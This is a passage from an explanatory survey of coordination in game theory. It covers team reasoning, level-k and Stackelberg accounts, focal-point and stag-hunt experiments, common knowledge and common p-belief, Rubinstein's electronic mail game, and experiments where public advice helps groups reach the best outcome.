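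If the pair's interest is the sum of the two payoffs, Hi-Lo is worth 20 when both choose High, 10 when both choose Low and nothing when their choices differ. The stag hunt is worth 20 when both join, 14 when both play safe and 7 when only one joins. Ann therefore picks High in Hi-Lo and joins in the stag hunt. The method works whenever a single combination is best for the group, provided the members think this way.

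Team reasoning helps players in Hi-Lo because they compare whole combinations of choices instead of only their own options. It is easy to confuse with generosity, which does not solve the game. A player who cares about the pair's total but still asks "what should I do, given what the other does?" is no closer to an answer.

The main objection is that this abandons the idea that a rational person does the best she can as an individual. In standard theory, a player's payoffs already include everything she cares about, so a group's aims can add nothing. Colman and colleagues accept this as a theoretical problem but point out that the cash in an experiment does not capture everything the players care about. The experiments can therefore show whether people reason this way, even if theorists dispute whether they ought to.

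A critic can also accept that Ann and Bob should both choose High, but ask why Ann should choose it if Bob may not be thinking of them as a team.

### Whether team reasoning needs assurance

Colman and colleagues say that in every version of the theory, people reason as a team only when they expect the others to do so. Bacharach quantified this expectation by assuming that each player reasons as a member of the team with probability ω (omega), and that the value of ω is common knowledge. Players who reason as a team choose the plan with the best expected result for the group, allowing for the chance that the other player reasons individually.

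In the 7-or-10 stag hunt, suppose anyone who lapses plays safe. They get 7 whatever the team reasoners do, so only the team reasoners' payoffs affect which plan is better. A team reasoner gets 10 with probability ω if the plan is to join, and 7 if the plan is to play safe, so joining is the better plan only if ω is at least 0.7. An individual reasoner needs the same confidence to join. In this game, team reasoning therefore doesn't lower the threshold, but it does require Ann's confidence to be about how Bob thinks rather than what he will do.

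In Hi-Lo, if players who lapse toss a coin, High is the better plan however small ω is. If players who lapse always pick Low, ω has to be at least two thirds for High to be the better plan. This threshold is higher than the one third an individual reasoner needs, because a mismatch also hurts the player who lapsed.

Sugden's account also requires assurance, meaning that a person has reason to do her part only if she has grounds for confidence that the others will do theirs. This protects her from acting for a team that does not exist, but it seems to bring back the earlier circularity. Deciding how to reason becomes a coordination dilemma itself, because if Ann will reason as a team member only if Bob does, and Bob only if Ann does, then it is equally consistent for both to do so or for neither to.

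Bacharach's solution is that the situation, rather than a decision, prompts people to think as "we", and ω measures how often it does. Faillo and colleagues list conditions that theorists have proposed as prompts, including that the players could get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone, that nobody gains by deserting the joint plan, and that the players' payoffs tend to rise and fall together. Hi-Lo meets all three. The stag hunt meets the first two, but the players' payoffs diverge when only one joins the hunt.

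On this view, Ann needs evidence that people in Bob's position see the game as a shared problem, but she does not need a promise from him. Publicly telling both players which outcome is best for them could provide that evidence, even if they had already worked it out.

### Where the accounts disagree

The table sets out what each account implies for Hi-Lo, the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma.

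| Account | What a player supposes about the other | Hi-Lo | 7-or-10 stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schelling and Lewis | May pick whatever stands out | High | Join, if the tendency is strong enough | Stay out |
| Level-k, with a random level 0 | Is less sophisticated | High | Play safe | Stay out |
| Stackelberg heuristic | Will foresee the choice and reply to it | High | Join | Stay out |
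| Social projection, with a certain match | Will choose the same | High | Join | Join |
| Team reasoning | Also reasons as a team member | High | Join, if ω is high enough | Join, if ω is high enough |

More than 96 per cent of people choose High in Hi-Lo, but all of the accounts predict this, so the result cannot decide between them. The stag hunt is a better test. Colman and Stirk (1998) had 100 people play all twelve essentially different games with two players and two choices. Players significantly preferred the Stackelberg heuristic's answer in the nine games where it gives one, and Colman and colleagues report that 79 per cent chose the stag in the stag hunt.

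This result is hard to reconcile with a level-k model in which everyone plays safe, although a level-1 player would also join if the safe option's payoff were low enough. It does not favour the Stackelberg heuristic over team reasoning, because both recommend the same choice. When players explained their choices, they mentioned maximising the joint payoff, which is the reason a team reasoner would give, more often in the games that the heuristic solves than in the others.

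### Games designed to separate the accounts

Colman and colleagues designed twelve games with three or four options per player, none of which has an obvious best outcome. In their first game, the player choosing the row faced these payoffs, depending on the other's choice:

| Own choice | Other picks A | Other picks B | Other picks C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 2 |

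A level-1 player picks B, which has the highest average payoff. The Stackelberg heuristic leads to A, because the other player's best reply to A is A, which gives this player 3, whereas the best replies to B and C give this player 2. A team reasoner picks C, because the players' total is largest when both choose C, with 2 for this player and 5 for the other. Of the 68 people who played at the University of Leicester, 28 chose B, 25 chose A and 15 chose C.

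In the four games with four options, each account predicted a different choice. Level-1 reasoning matched 46 per cent of choices, team reasoning 27, the Stackelberg heuristic 18 and level-2 reasoning 9. A second experiment with 59 people gave almost the same pattern. But players most often endorsed avoiding the worst payoff as their reason, which in many of these games leads to the same choice as level-1 reasoning. In addition, 79 per cent of players reported using more than one kind of reasoning in the same game.

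Faillo and colleagues suspect that these payoff tables were too difficult for the participants. Level-1 players ignore the other player's incentives, so a large share of level-1 choices may mean only that the participants found the task hard. A game with several unequal outcomes and no clear best one is also very different from the stag hunt.

Bardsley, Mehta, Starmer and Sugden tried simpler games in *Explaining Focal Points* (2010). In a typical one, which Faillo and colleagues describe, two players each choose one of five options and get nothing unless they choose the same one. Four options pay 10 to each player and the fifth pays 9. The options have labels, but no label makes its option stand out.

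Level-k players choose one of the four 10s. Team reasoners should notice that the pair has no way of agreeing on which 10. If both pick one at random, they match a quarter of the time, for an expected payoff of 2.5 each. Both can identify the 9 because there is only one, and if both choose it, each gets 9 for certain.

The researchers ran one experiment in Amsterdam and another in Nottingham. Large majorities chose the 9 in Amsterdam, but people in Nottingham chose all five options about equally often, which fits neither theory. Both experiments also included pure coordination games, with different labels in the two cities. Taking all the evidence together, Bardsley and colleagues read the Amsterdam experiment as strong support for team reasoning and the Nottingham experiment as support for cognitive hierarchy theory. They suggested that habits of thought had carried over from one kind of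 game to the other. In the Amsterdam coordination games, the label that stood out was the odd one out, which may have led players to look for an odd one out among the payoffs too.

Faillo and colleagues followed this up in 2014 with 126 students at the University of Trento. Each student played 18 games with changing partners and learned no results until the end. The screen showed three circles, each giving an amount in euros for "you" and for "the other", and a pair earned money only if both clicked on the same circle. Two circles mirrored each other and the third was different. In every game, team reasoning favours the third circle, because two players who aim for the other two have only an even chance of meeting. These are six of the games:

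| First and second circles | Third circle | Level-k prediction for the third circle | Share who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 each in both | 11 each | Everyone above level 0 | 96.0% |
| 11 and 9, or 9 and 11 | 10 each | Nobody above level 0 | 88.9% |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 9 each | Nobody above level 0 | 69.0% |
| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 8 each | Nobody above level 0 | 43.7% |
| 10 each in both | 9 each | Nobody above level 0 | 13.5% |
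| 10 and 9, or 9 and 10 | 8 and 7 | Nobody above level 0 | 1.6% |

The first game has a best outcome, and nearly everyone chose it. In the others, neither theory correctly predicts the pattern. Level-k theory cannot account for the second and third rows even if people dislike unequal payoffs. A level-1 player would have to prefer 9 euros for each player to 10 for herself and 9 for the other, which means giving up a euro to avoid being ahead.

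Team reasoning fails just as badly in the last two rows. In the game with two 10s and a 9, players would have earned 9 euros each if everyone had chosen the 9. Given the students' actual choices, a randomly matched pair could expect only about 4 euros each. The position of the circles did little to help them choose the same 10. Faillo and colleagues cite another experiment in which players sent each other written recommendations, and very few messages mentioned the difficulty of agreeing on one of two identical options. Apparently many people see that 10 is more than 9 without considering whether both partners will manage to choose the same 10.

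More players chose the third circle when it paid both players the same, and fewer did when both of the other circles were at least as good for everyone. Players also chose it more often when its payoffs were less unequal than those of the alternatives. When the third circle paid 11 and 10 and the alternatives paid 12 and 9, 69 per cent chose it, compared with only 19.8 per cent when those payoffs were swapped.

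Most of the students acted in line with team reasoning in some games and individual reasoning in others, and Faillo and colleagues conclude that the game influences which way people think. They also considered a rival explanation, in which clever team reasoners avoid the third circle because they expect naive partners to go for the 10s. This would fit these results, but not those of other experiments in which small conflicts of interest weakened focal points.

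None of the Trento games had a safe option, so they didn't directly test the risk in the stag hunt. Bardsley and Ule (2017) came closer to testing it. According to Faillo and colleagues, that study used games in which one equilibrium was best for everyone but the payoffs from failing to match would steer level-k players away from it. The results supported team reasoning.

### When the better payoff has the less obvious label

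Payoffs can also compete with labels for players' attention. *The Power of Focal Points is Strong* (Bodoff, 2020) tested this with 31 pairs of words. Two players each chose one word from a pair and earned points only if they chose the same one. In most pairs, they earned more for matching on the word that people were less likely to think of.

To set the payoffs, Bodoff asked 25 people how likely they would be to pick each word if asked to choose one, and asked 37 others to guess the average answer. Another 38 people then played the game and almost always chose the word with the higher payoff. Although "Europe" was the more prominent word in its pair, 94 per cent chose "Nighttime", which paid 109 points against 87. When Bodoff shrank the payoff differences for the last 20 players, payoffs still predicted the choices best, though less completely.

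However, neither label in a pair was much more prominent than the other. On average, people guessed that the more prominent word had at most a 60 per cent chance of being picked. The result shows that a better payoff outweighs a slight advantage in prominence, but it is weak evidence of what would happen with a famous landmark.

A second study used the same pairs of words, but each pair appeared beside a picture, and players chose a word "for this image". The rule for earning points was unchanged. Players usually chose the word that fitted the picture better, even when the other was worth more points. For a picture that went with "night" and "Europe", for example, people judged "night" the better fit, and Bodoff set its payoff at 70 points against 108 for "Europe". In the model that best predicted choices, players went by fit and used the payoffs only when the two words fitted about equally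 well. The predictions of a model based on payoffs alone ran opposite to what people chose.

Perhaps some players treated this as a test of describing pictures correctly. Bodoff replies that the instructions made clear that only matching earned points. If players understood that, the result is a problem for team reasoning. In every pair of words but one, one word was worth more points than the other, so both players could have matched by choosing it, whereas they could disagree about which word fitted the picture better. Yet they often didn't choose the word worth more points, apparently because the picture suggested a different way to match.

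## Common knowledge and the kinds of shared knowledge that fall short of it

Nearly every argument so far has assumed that the players have common knowledge of the payoffs. Taken literally, this is a strong assumption, because it requires an endless series of statements about who knows what, which nobody can think through. People also often get their information from messages that may not arrive. How much this matters depends on how well a group can coordinate with less than common knowledge.

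### Two definitions

K(E) means that everyone in the group knows some fact E, for example that a venture pays 10 to each player if both join, that an adviser has recommended joining, or that a project needs a certain total to go ahead. K(E) is first-level mutual knowledge, K(K(E)) (everyone knows that everyone knows E) is second-level mutual knowledge, and so on. In the hierarchical account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, E is common knowledge if every statement in this infinite series is true.

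The other definition uses a single event that refers to itself. An event is public if it cannot happen without everyone knowing that it has happened. E is common knowledge if a public event has happened and E follows from it. The logician Jon Barwise expressed the circularity more directly: E is common knowledge if everyone knows E and also knows that E is common knowledge. (Strictly, common knowledge of E is the broadest condition that fits this description, because a contradiction fits it too.)

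The definitions agree for people who draw every conclusion that follows from what they know. Suppose an experimenter reads the payoffs aloud to Ann and Bob, who can see each other listening. Both know that she has read them out, and both know that she could not have done so without the other knowing it. Each therefore knows that the other knows, and the same reasoning gives every higher level. Conversely, if the payoffs are common knowledge, everyone knows that they are, so the fact that they are common knowledge counts as a public event.

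Ann and Bob do not have to work through these levels. For Lewis, they only need to have reason to believe each one. On his account, an event produces the whole series if it gives everyone reason to believe that it happened and that the others have reason to believe so too, and if everyone knows that they all draw the same conclusions from it. The series can break down if Ann thinks that Bob wasn't listening or didn't understand.

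### How one missing level can prevent a revolt

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by the game theorist Michael Chwe in which four people are each willing to revolt only if at least three people, including themselves, take part. Each person knows their own threshold but knows another person's only if the two of them talk.

Suppose the four live around a square and talk only to their next-door neighbours. Each then knows that three people, themselves and both neighbours, would join a revolt of three. Yet nobody revolts, because nobody knows about the person opposite. Person 1, for example, does not know whether person 3 would ever revolt. If person 3 never would, person 2, who talks to persons 1 and 3 but not to person 4, could not count on three participants and would stay at home. Person 1 therefore cannot rely on person 2, and the others reason in the same way.

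Now suppose that persons 1, 2 and 3 all talk to one another, while person 4 talks only to person 3. There are still four links, but the willingness of the first three is now common knowledge among them, so they can revolt. Common knowledge doesn't guarantee that they will, because everyone staying at home is still an equilibrium. Chwe simply assumes that people reach the equilibrium with the most participants.

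### The electronic mail game

In Chwe's square, people know that enough others are willing but do not know that the others know it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed that without common knowledge, any finite number of levels of knowledge, even ten or twenty, can help a group coordinate no more than having none.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two friends, Ann and Bob, want to have dinner at whichever branch of a restaurant their favourite chef is working in that day. The chef is at branch A with probability 0.51 and at branch B with probability 0.49. The worst result is to go to B alone, because a solitary diner there must pay a large parking fee.

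| Own choice and the other's choice | Payoff if the chef is at A | Payoff if the chef is at B |
|---|---|---|
| A, and the other picks A | 2 | 0 |
| A, and the other picks B | 0 | 0 |
| B, and the other picks A | −4 | −4 |
| B, and the other picks B | 0 | 2 |

Ann learns where the chef is, but Bob does not. If the chef's location were common knowledge, they could always meet him and get 2 each. But they can't talk. Ann's computer sends Bob a message if, and only if, the chef is at B. Each computer automatically confirms every message it receives, including confirmations. Every message has a small chance of getting lost, so the exchange eventually stops.

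If ten messages arrive, both friends know that the chef is at B, and they know a good deal about each other's knowledge of it. It would seem safe to go there. The argument against doing so, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rubinstein's Proof* sets out, begins with the shortest exchanges and works up:

- Ann knows that the chef is at A, so her computer has sent nothing. She goes to A, which never pays her less than B.
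- Bob has received nothing. Either the chef is at A, or he is at B and Ann's message got lost. The first is more likely, and in that case Ann is at A and going to B would cost Bob 4. He goes to A.
- Ann knows that the chef is at B, but she has received no confirmation. Either her message got lost, or it arrived and Bob's confirmation got lost. The first is slightly more likely, because the second requires a successful delivery beforehand. If one message in ten gets lost, the probability is about 53 per cent. So Bob has probably received nothing and gone to A. Going to B would lose Ann more than 1 on average, and going to A costs her nothing. She goes to A.
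- Bob has received Ann's message and confirmed it, but has heard nothing more. His confirmation probably got lost, which would put Ann in the position just described. He goes to A.

The same step applies no matter how many confirmations have arrived, so both friends go to A every day and average 1.02 each, as they would without e-mail. Rubinstein noted that this conflicts with what we would expect people to do, since after seventeen messages both would surely go to B.

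*The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (Bolander, Engelhardt and Nicolet, 2020) gives a simpler argument that two hikers with unreliable phones can never guarantee a meeting by exchanging messages. If some number of delivered messages were enough to make the meeting certain, there would be a smallest such number. The sender of the last of these messages would not know whether it had arrived. If it had not, there would be one message too few to make the meeting certain, so the sender could not be sure of the meeting.

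Rubinstein's result is stronger, because it applies even to players who would accept some risk, but it depends on the payoffs. When the chef is at B, going there is worthwhile only if the other friend goes with probability at least two thirds, and each friend believes the chance that their own last message arrived is just under one half. If a friend lost 1 instead of 4 on a wasted trip to B, a probability of one third would be enough, and the argument would fail at its third step. In a stag hunt with a joint payoff of 10, the threshold is a safe payoff of 5, the same as for risk dominance, so the argument works with a safe payoff of 7. *Faulty Communication*, a later article on the game, extends the result to messages with more realistic timing and to more than two players.

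### When high probability is enough

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs*, relaxed common knowledge in another way, by replacing knowledge with belief of probability at least *p*. E is common *p*-belief if everyone believes E with probability at least *p*, everyone believes with probability at least *p* that everyone does so, and so on without end. The self-referring definition also has a counterpart, based on an event that cannot happen without everyone believing, with probability at least *p*, that it has happened.

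The 7-or-10 stag hunt shows why this can be enough. Suppose the joint venture is available on half of all days, and joining yields nothing on the others. When it is available, a loudspeaker in each player's room announces it. Each loudspeaker works nine times in ten, independently of the other.

Ann hears the announcement and is 90 per cent sure, but not certain, that Bob has heard it too. They therefore don't have even second-level mutual knowledge that the venture is available. But if both have heard the announcement, each is 90 per cent sure that both have. Ann is therefore at least 90 per cent sure that Bob is 90 per cent sure that both have heard it, and the same is true at every further level. Her confidence does not shrink from one level to the next, because a single event, both of them hearing the announcement, makes all the levels true at once.

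If Bob joins whenever he hears the announcement, joining is worth 9 to Ann on average, compared with 7 for playing safe. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to join when they hear it and otherwise play safe. This holds for any loudspeakers that work at least 70 per cent of the time. But it is also an equilibrium for both to play safe every day, so common *p*-belief, like common knowledge, allows the best outcome but does not guarantee it.

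The more people who must join, the more reliable the loudspeaker has to be. If five people must all join, someone who has heard the announcement can be only about 66 per cent sure that the other four have heard it too, so joining is worth less than 7.

In the e-mail game, the confirmations cause the problem. When the exchange stops, both friends are waiting for a reply, and each thinks their own last message probably got lost. They would do better without confirmations. Ann would send one message, believe it had very probably arrived, and go to B, and Bob would go there if he received it. With these payoffs, that is an equilibrium as long as no more than a third of messages get lost.

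Even with confirmations, a plan to go to B after the first message would serve both friends well on average, because the exchange seldom breaks down so early. But Ann would want to abandon the plan whenever her first message went unanswered. Long exchanges may also be rare in practice. Binmore and Samuelson (2001) showed that if sending messages or attending to them takes effort or money, long exchanges either do not occur or go unread.

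### Doubts about whether anyone has common knowledge

Some philosophers doubt that people ever have common knowledge, even of what is in front of them. In an argument by Harvey Lederman (2018), two people look at a toy sailboat with a mast 300 centimetres tall. Because eyesight is inexact, a person to whom the mast looks 300 centimetres tall can't be sure it doesn't look 299 to the other, and someone to whom it looks 299 can't be sure it doesn't look 298 to the first person. After 200 such steps the chain reaches 100 centimetres, so it is not even common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Lederman extends the argument to every source of public information.

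In *Common Knowledge, Regained*, Gonczarowski and Moses (2024) discuss a similar problem about timing. Suppose Ann sends Bob a message that takes either one or two seconds to arrive, and Bob doesn't know when she sent it. After two seconds, Ann knows that he has it. But if it has only just arrived, Bob can't rule out that it took one second, in which case Ann would not yet be sure that he had it. She must wait another second before she knows that he knows that she knows. Each further level takes more time, so the series is never complete. Video calls have the same problem because internet delays vary, and handshakes have it because the time nerves take to carry signals is uncertain.

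Immerman (2021) replies to Lederman that people often know of gaps that break the chain. If both observers knew that someone had stolen all the masts between 100 and 300 centimetres tall, neither would have to consider whether the mast looked 299 centimetres tall to the other. For the timing problem, Gonczarowski and Moses propose a new definition that doesn't require everyone to know at the same moment. Ann must know when she sends the message that Bob will know when he receives it that she knew when she sent it, and so on. Even a note that takes a carrier pigeon seven or eight hours to deliver then becomes common knowledge, provided the pigeon always arrives. The definition does not help in the e-mail game, where messages can get lost.

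A more general reply is that players can coordinate with common *p*-belief instead of common knowledge. Players in the 7-or-10 stag hunt need only be 70 per cent sure of each other, so they can succeed even if the sceptics are right about knowledge. The philosopher Cédric Paternotte has argued that this weaker state is what people ordinarily mean by common knowledge.

The reply works for the loudspeakers but not for every version of the sailboat. If masts of all heights are about equally likely, someone who sees the mast as exactly at some cut-off height must think there is about an even chance that the other person sees it as shorter. Common belief at 70 per cent then fails for the same reason that small errors lead to the safe outcome in global games. An announcement avoids this difficulty because it is either made or not made, with no cases in between.

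Lederman thinks coordination requires neither common knowledge nor a substitute for it. On this view, the mistake in the e-mail argument is to assume common knowledge that both friends are rational. If Ann thinks it likely enough that Bob will simply go to B after a message or two, she should go there too.

### What people infer from a public event

*The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker, 2014) examines how private, shared and common knowledge affect people's willingness to coordinate. *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge* (De Freitas, Huang and Pinker, 2026) describes research of this kind in which participants imagined themselves as hunters who could not talk to each other. Participants were more likely to choose the joint hunt when both hunters could see a smoke signal announcing large quarry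 than when the hunters had learned of the quarry through a series of one-way messages.

This fits the theory, but Bolander and colleagues report that willingness to coordinate did not vary with the payoffs. It should have varied if people were comparing their confidence with a threshold.

It was also unclear whether the public signal worked by changing what people thought about each other's knowledge. A signal can coordinate animals that don't think about each other's knowledge, such as corals, which release their eggs and sperm at the full moon. De Freitas and colleagues therefore tested whether people infer many levels of knowledge from a public event.

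Their first study had 60 participants, recruited online, after nine others were excluded for failing comprehension checks. Each participant read three stories about two characters, Edward and Sally. In one story, a car crashes in front of a garden. In the public version, Edward and Sally are talking in the garden when it happens. In the asymmetrical version, only Edward is there, and Sally's roommate phones her to say that the car crashed and that Edward saw it. In the reciprocal version, the roommate then tells Edward about the call, so each knows that the other knows, but nothing beyond that follows.

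Participants rated from 1 to 100 how certain they were that Edward was having each of four thoughts. The first was that a crash had just happened. The others involved two, four or six levels of knowledge about knowledge, and the two-level thought was that Sally knew he was aware of the crash. In the public versions, the average rating was 87.7 for the first thought and 76.2, 74.1 and 72.5 for the other three. Where the story did not support these more complicated thoughts, their ratings were much lower but still higher than the story justified.

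The researchers also wrote a thought with 18 levels, which was impossible to follow. They asked participants which of three commentators they agreed with, rather than whether Edward was thinking the thought. The first felt that Edward and Sally had the knowledge however many levels one added, the second felt that they lacked it, and the third saw no way to tell. For public events, 63.3 per cent of participants agreed with the first commentator, the correct answer under the self-referring definition. In the asymmetrical versions, 23.3 per cent also agreed with the first commentator, which was a mistake.

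De Freitas and colleagues used animations in their second study, in case the long sentences had caused the errors. The 57 participants, after two exclusions, watched two security guards see a student spill coffee in a library. In the public version, the guards stood in the open, and arrows showed that each saw the spill and saw the other see it. In the private version, bookshelves hid them from each other. In the first of two intermediate versions, each guard secretly saw the other looking. In the second, each also learned from security footage that the other had seen them.

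This time, 89.5 per cent endorsed the 18-level thought in the public version and 17.5 per cent in the private one. Participants in the private version also rated thoughts about what the other guard knew at about 30 to 36 on average, when the right answer was close to zero. De Freitas and colleagues attribute this mainly to people's tendency to assume that others know what they know, although some participants may have avoided the ends of the scale. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, thinking that asymmetrical information justified two levels of belief until the third noticed the error.

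Both samples were small, and participants' ratings differed a lot. The pattern expected of a perfect reasoner explained about 13 per cent of the variation in individual ratings in the first study and 15 per cent in the second. Participants also judged what fictional characters knew, rather than coordinating with anyone themselves, so the studies cannot show whether these inferences lead people to cooperate.

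### Acting on a few levels of knowledge

People tend to see common knowledge where there is none, and this can hurt them. In a game that Bolander and colleagues call the Canteen Dilemma, two coworkers arrive at work between 8:10 and 9:10, always ten minutes apart. Each sees only their own arrival time and goes either to the canteen or to the office. They do best if both go to the canteen before 9:00, and nearly as well if both go to the office. They receive a large penalty if they go to different places or if either goes to the canteen at 9:00 or later.

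Someone who arrives at 8:50 has time for coffee, but a colleague may have arrived at 9:00, too late to have any. Someone who arrives at 8:40 knows that both have time, but the colleague may have arrived at 8:50 and not know that both do. Arriving ten minutes earlier adds one more level of knowledge, but no arrival time is early enough to make it common knowledge that both can have coffee. Anyone who arrives at 9:00 has to go to the office, so going to the canteen is risky at 8:50, which makes it risky at 8:40, and so on back to 8:10. The two players can rule out a mismatch only if both always go to the office.

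Bolander and colleagues had 680 people play online for up to ten rounds. Each started with a $10 bonus. A mismatch could cost a player $9.21 in a single round, while two confident players lost only one cent each if they met in the canteen and two cents each if they both went to the office. If both had always gone to the office and said they were very certain, each would have kept $9.80. On average, players kept $2.36, and more than half lost the whole bonus. A separate group of 122 students played 30 rounds without real money and did only slightly better.

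About 90 per cent of players went to the canteen when they arrived at 8:40, and about half did so at 8:50. When one player in a pair arrived at 8:50, the two ended up in different places almost half the time. Players did not learn to avoid this over repeated rounds. Afterwards, the researchers asked players which arrival time they could have agreed on in advance as safe for going to the canteen, and fewer than 4 per cent correctly answered that there was none. When asked about arriving at 8:10, 89 per cent said it would be common knowledge that both had arrived before 9:00, though Bolander and colleagues concede that some may have used the phrase in its everyday sense.

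Individual players may have chosen well despite the losses, given what the others were doing. Someone who arrived at 8:40 had roughly a three in four chance that the colleague would go to the canteen, so going there was the better choice. The office offers no guaranteed payoff like the 7 in the stag hunt, because going there carries the same penalty if the colleague is in the canteen. To avoid the losses, both players would have had to change their plan together.

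### Coordination when only some people see the best option

In the Canteen Dilemma, people acted on a few levels of shared knowledge and lost money. Külpmann and Khantadze (2016), in *Identifying the reasons for coordination failure in a laboratory experiment*, tested a situation in which acting without common knowledge was sensible. They showed 130 people at the University of Warwick a disc with two black and three white sectors. Two players won £5 each if they picked the same sector. Each player's disc was randomly rotated and flipped, so they could not use a sector's position to coordinate.

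In a game where two players try to pick the same sector of a disc, one white sector lies between the two black ones, so players can recognise it however the disc is turned. Two players who both notice this can match every time by picking that sector. Players who do not notice it do best by picking a black sector, which matches another player's black sector half the time. A player who has noticed it cannot tell whether their partner has, so the best option is not common knowledge.

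To find out who had noticed the special sector, Külpmann and Khantadze also had each person pick a sector twice, with a prize for picking the same one both times. Fifty-eight per cent picked the special sector twice. In another task, participants predicted what someone else would pick when doing this task alone. Among those who had noticed the special sector, about 76 per cent chose it both when predicting and when coordinating with a partner.

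About 9 per cent of those who had noticed the special sector chose black in both of these tasks, presumably because they doubted that others had noticed it. Another 9 per cent predicted that others would pick the special sector but chose black when they had to coordinate. Külpmann and Khantadze infer that these people doubted that their partners would expect them to have noticed it. If so, doubts about what others believe can prevent coordination even when someone thinks the others are capable. But each group had only about seven people.

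The majority's success is encouraging, but they did not need much confidence that their partners would choose the special sector. Choosing it is worthwhile if the partner does so with probability at least one third, less than half of what the 7-or-10 stag hunt requires. At least 44 per cent of all participants chose it, so someone who had noticed it was right to risk choosing it.

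## Experiments with public advice to choose the best outcome

Players looking for the special sector of the disc had to guess whether their partners had noticed it. An experimenter can remove this doubt by telling all the players, in front of one another, which choice is best for everyone. Several teams of economists have tried this, mostly in the minimum-effort game, where large groups tend to end up in the worst equilibrium without outside help.

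Advice tests the value of common knowledge of the best outcome more directly than other remedies do, because it changes little else. The players already have the payoff table and the experimenter has explained it, so a message pointing out that everyone earns most if all choose 7 gives them no new information about the payoffs. It binds nobody and leaves all seven equilibria in place. But it makes one equilibrium prominent, and if the experimenter delivers it publicly, each player knows that the others have heard it too. A bonus for success changes the payoffs, and a conversation lets players make promises, so an improvement after either could have other causes.

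People may simply do what an experimenter tells them. If that were the whole explanation, they should follow bad advice as readily as good advice.

### Advice to pairs with few options

Van Huyck, Gillette and Battalio (1992), in *Credible assignments in coordination games*, gave advice to pairs of players who each had three options. The game had three equilibria, which both players ranked in the same order. Before every round, the experimenters projected a message on the wall and read it aloud. When the message recommended the best outcome, 98 per cent of pairs reached it. But according to Devetag, Hosni and Sillari (2013), in *You better play 7*, players did not find the advice credible when it recommended a different outcome or treated the two players unequally. This suggests that players were not simply obeying the experimenters.

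That test was easy, though, because the best outcome also required the least confidence in the partner. Chaudhuri, Zhou and colleagues (2006), in *Common and almost common knowledge of credible assignments in a coordination game*, tried a stag hunt, where the best outcome is the risky one. Without advice, most players failed to reach it. With advice, more than 90 per cent of pairs reached it, and it made no difference whether the experimenters only handed out the advice or also read it aloud.

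In the later experiments, when experimenters hand out written advice, every player gets the same sheet and knows that the others have it too. Economists usually call this almost common knowledge, and reserve "common knowledge" for advice that someone also reads aloud to the whole room. Devetag and colleagues point out that these labels are misleading. If everyone knows that everyone has the same sheet, and this fact is itself public, the sheet already produces every level of knowledge about what others know. Reading the advice aloud removes doubt about whether the others have read the sheet. Players with that doubt still have common *p*-belief, and whether *p* is high enough for them to coordinate depends on how many others they must rely on.

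As with the unreliable loudspeakers, players become less confident as the number of others grows. Suppose each of the others has a 90 per cent chance of having read the sheet properly, and anyone who hasn't will pick a low number. A player with one partner can then be at most 90 per cent sure that nobody will pick a low number. A player with seven others can be at most 48 per cent sure, which is below the even chance needed to make 7 a better choice than 1 in the minimum-effort game. Reading the sheet aloud should therefore make little difference to pairs and a good deal of difference to larger groups.

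### Advice handed down between groups of eight

In *Talking ourselves to efficiency*, Chaudhuri, Schotter and Sopher (2009) let the players write the advice. Groups of eight played ten rounds of the minimum-effort game with the original payoffs. Each player then wrote a free-form message to a successor, who took that player's place in a new group of eight. Players earned their own winnings plus what their successors won in the next generation, so they had a financial reason to advise well.

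In one version, each player saw only their own predecessor's advice, and the groups did not reach the best outcome. In another, all eight players received all eight pieces of advice on paper and knew that everyone had received them, but play still ended at the worst outcome. Groups reached the best outcome only when the experimenters also read the advice aloud. In the original experiment, with groups about twice as large and the same payoffs, the lowest number chosen never rose above 4.

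This is a striking difference for such a small change in procedure, but the experiment's design makes it hard to attribute all of it to the reading. Players wrote their advice after seeing how their own group had done. A group that did badly had reason to pass on discouraging advice, which would hurt the next group and make its advice even more discouraging. Devetag and colleagues note that many players told their successors to choose the safest number. The written advice may therefore have failed partly because of its content. The generations in a chain are also not independent trials, since an early success or failure can affect all the later ones.

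Mixed advice is particularly dangerous in this game. If seven messages recommend 7 and one recommends 1, and the experimenter reads out all eight, everyone learns that one player's predecessor advised choosing 1. If that player complies, 1 becomes the best reply for all the others. Reading advice aloud makes disagreement common knowledge as effectively as agreement, so a group may need advice that is unanimous as well as public.

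### One message, on paper or aloud

For a fair comparison of the two forms of delivery, the advice has to be the same in both. Chaudhuri and Paichayontvijit (2010) wrote the advice themselves for the experiment in *Recommended play and performance bonuses in the minimum effort coordination game*. Their earlier working paper, *Credible Assignments and Performance Bonuses in the Minimum Effort Coordination Game*, describes the experiment at length.

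Students at the University of Auckland played in groups of five, each picking a number from 1.1 to 1.7. Each student earned the group's lowest number minus half their own, in New Zealand dollars. They earned 85 cents each if everyone picked 1.7 and 55 cents each if everyone picked 1.1. A student who picked 1.7 while someone else picked 1.1 earned 25 cents. As in the original game, picking 1.7 rather than 1.1 earns at least as much on average if there is at least an even chance that all the others pick 1.7. If the four others choose independently, each must have about an 84 per cent chance of picking 1.7.

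The groups played five rounds without advice. Then every student received a sheet advising them to pick 1.7 in each round and explaining that everyone would earn 85 cents if they all did so, and less if even one did not. In roughly half the sessions with advice, the experimenter also read the sheet aloud. The students then played ten more rounds with no further reminder. In some sessions the groups kept the same members throughout, and in others the computer formed new groups at random after every round.

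| Share of rounds in which all five picked the top number | Before advice | Advice on paper | Advice on paper and aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 1% | 56% | 88% |
| Re-matched groups | 0% | 8% | 5% |

In the fixed groups, reading the advice aloud nearly eliminated failure. When groups that heard the advice missed the best outcome, their lowest number was always 1.6. Among groups that only had the sheet, 22 per cent of rounds had a lowest number of 1.1 or 1.2. The working paper also reports that every player in the groups that heard the advice chose 1.7 from the second round onwards, but that would put the figure in the table at 90 per cent or more, so one of the two must be slightly off. Three more groups heard the advice in a session that started late and ended early, and they picked the top number in all five rounds they had left.

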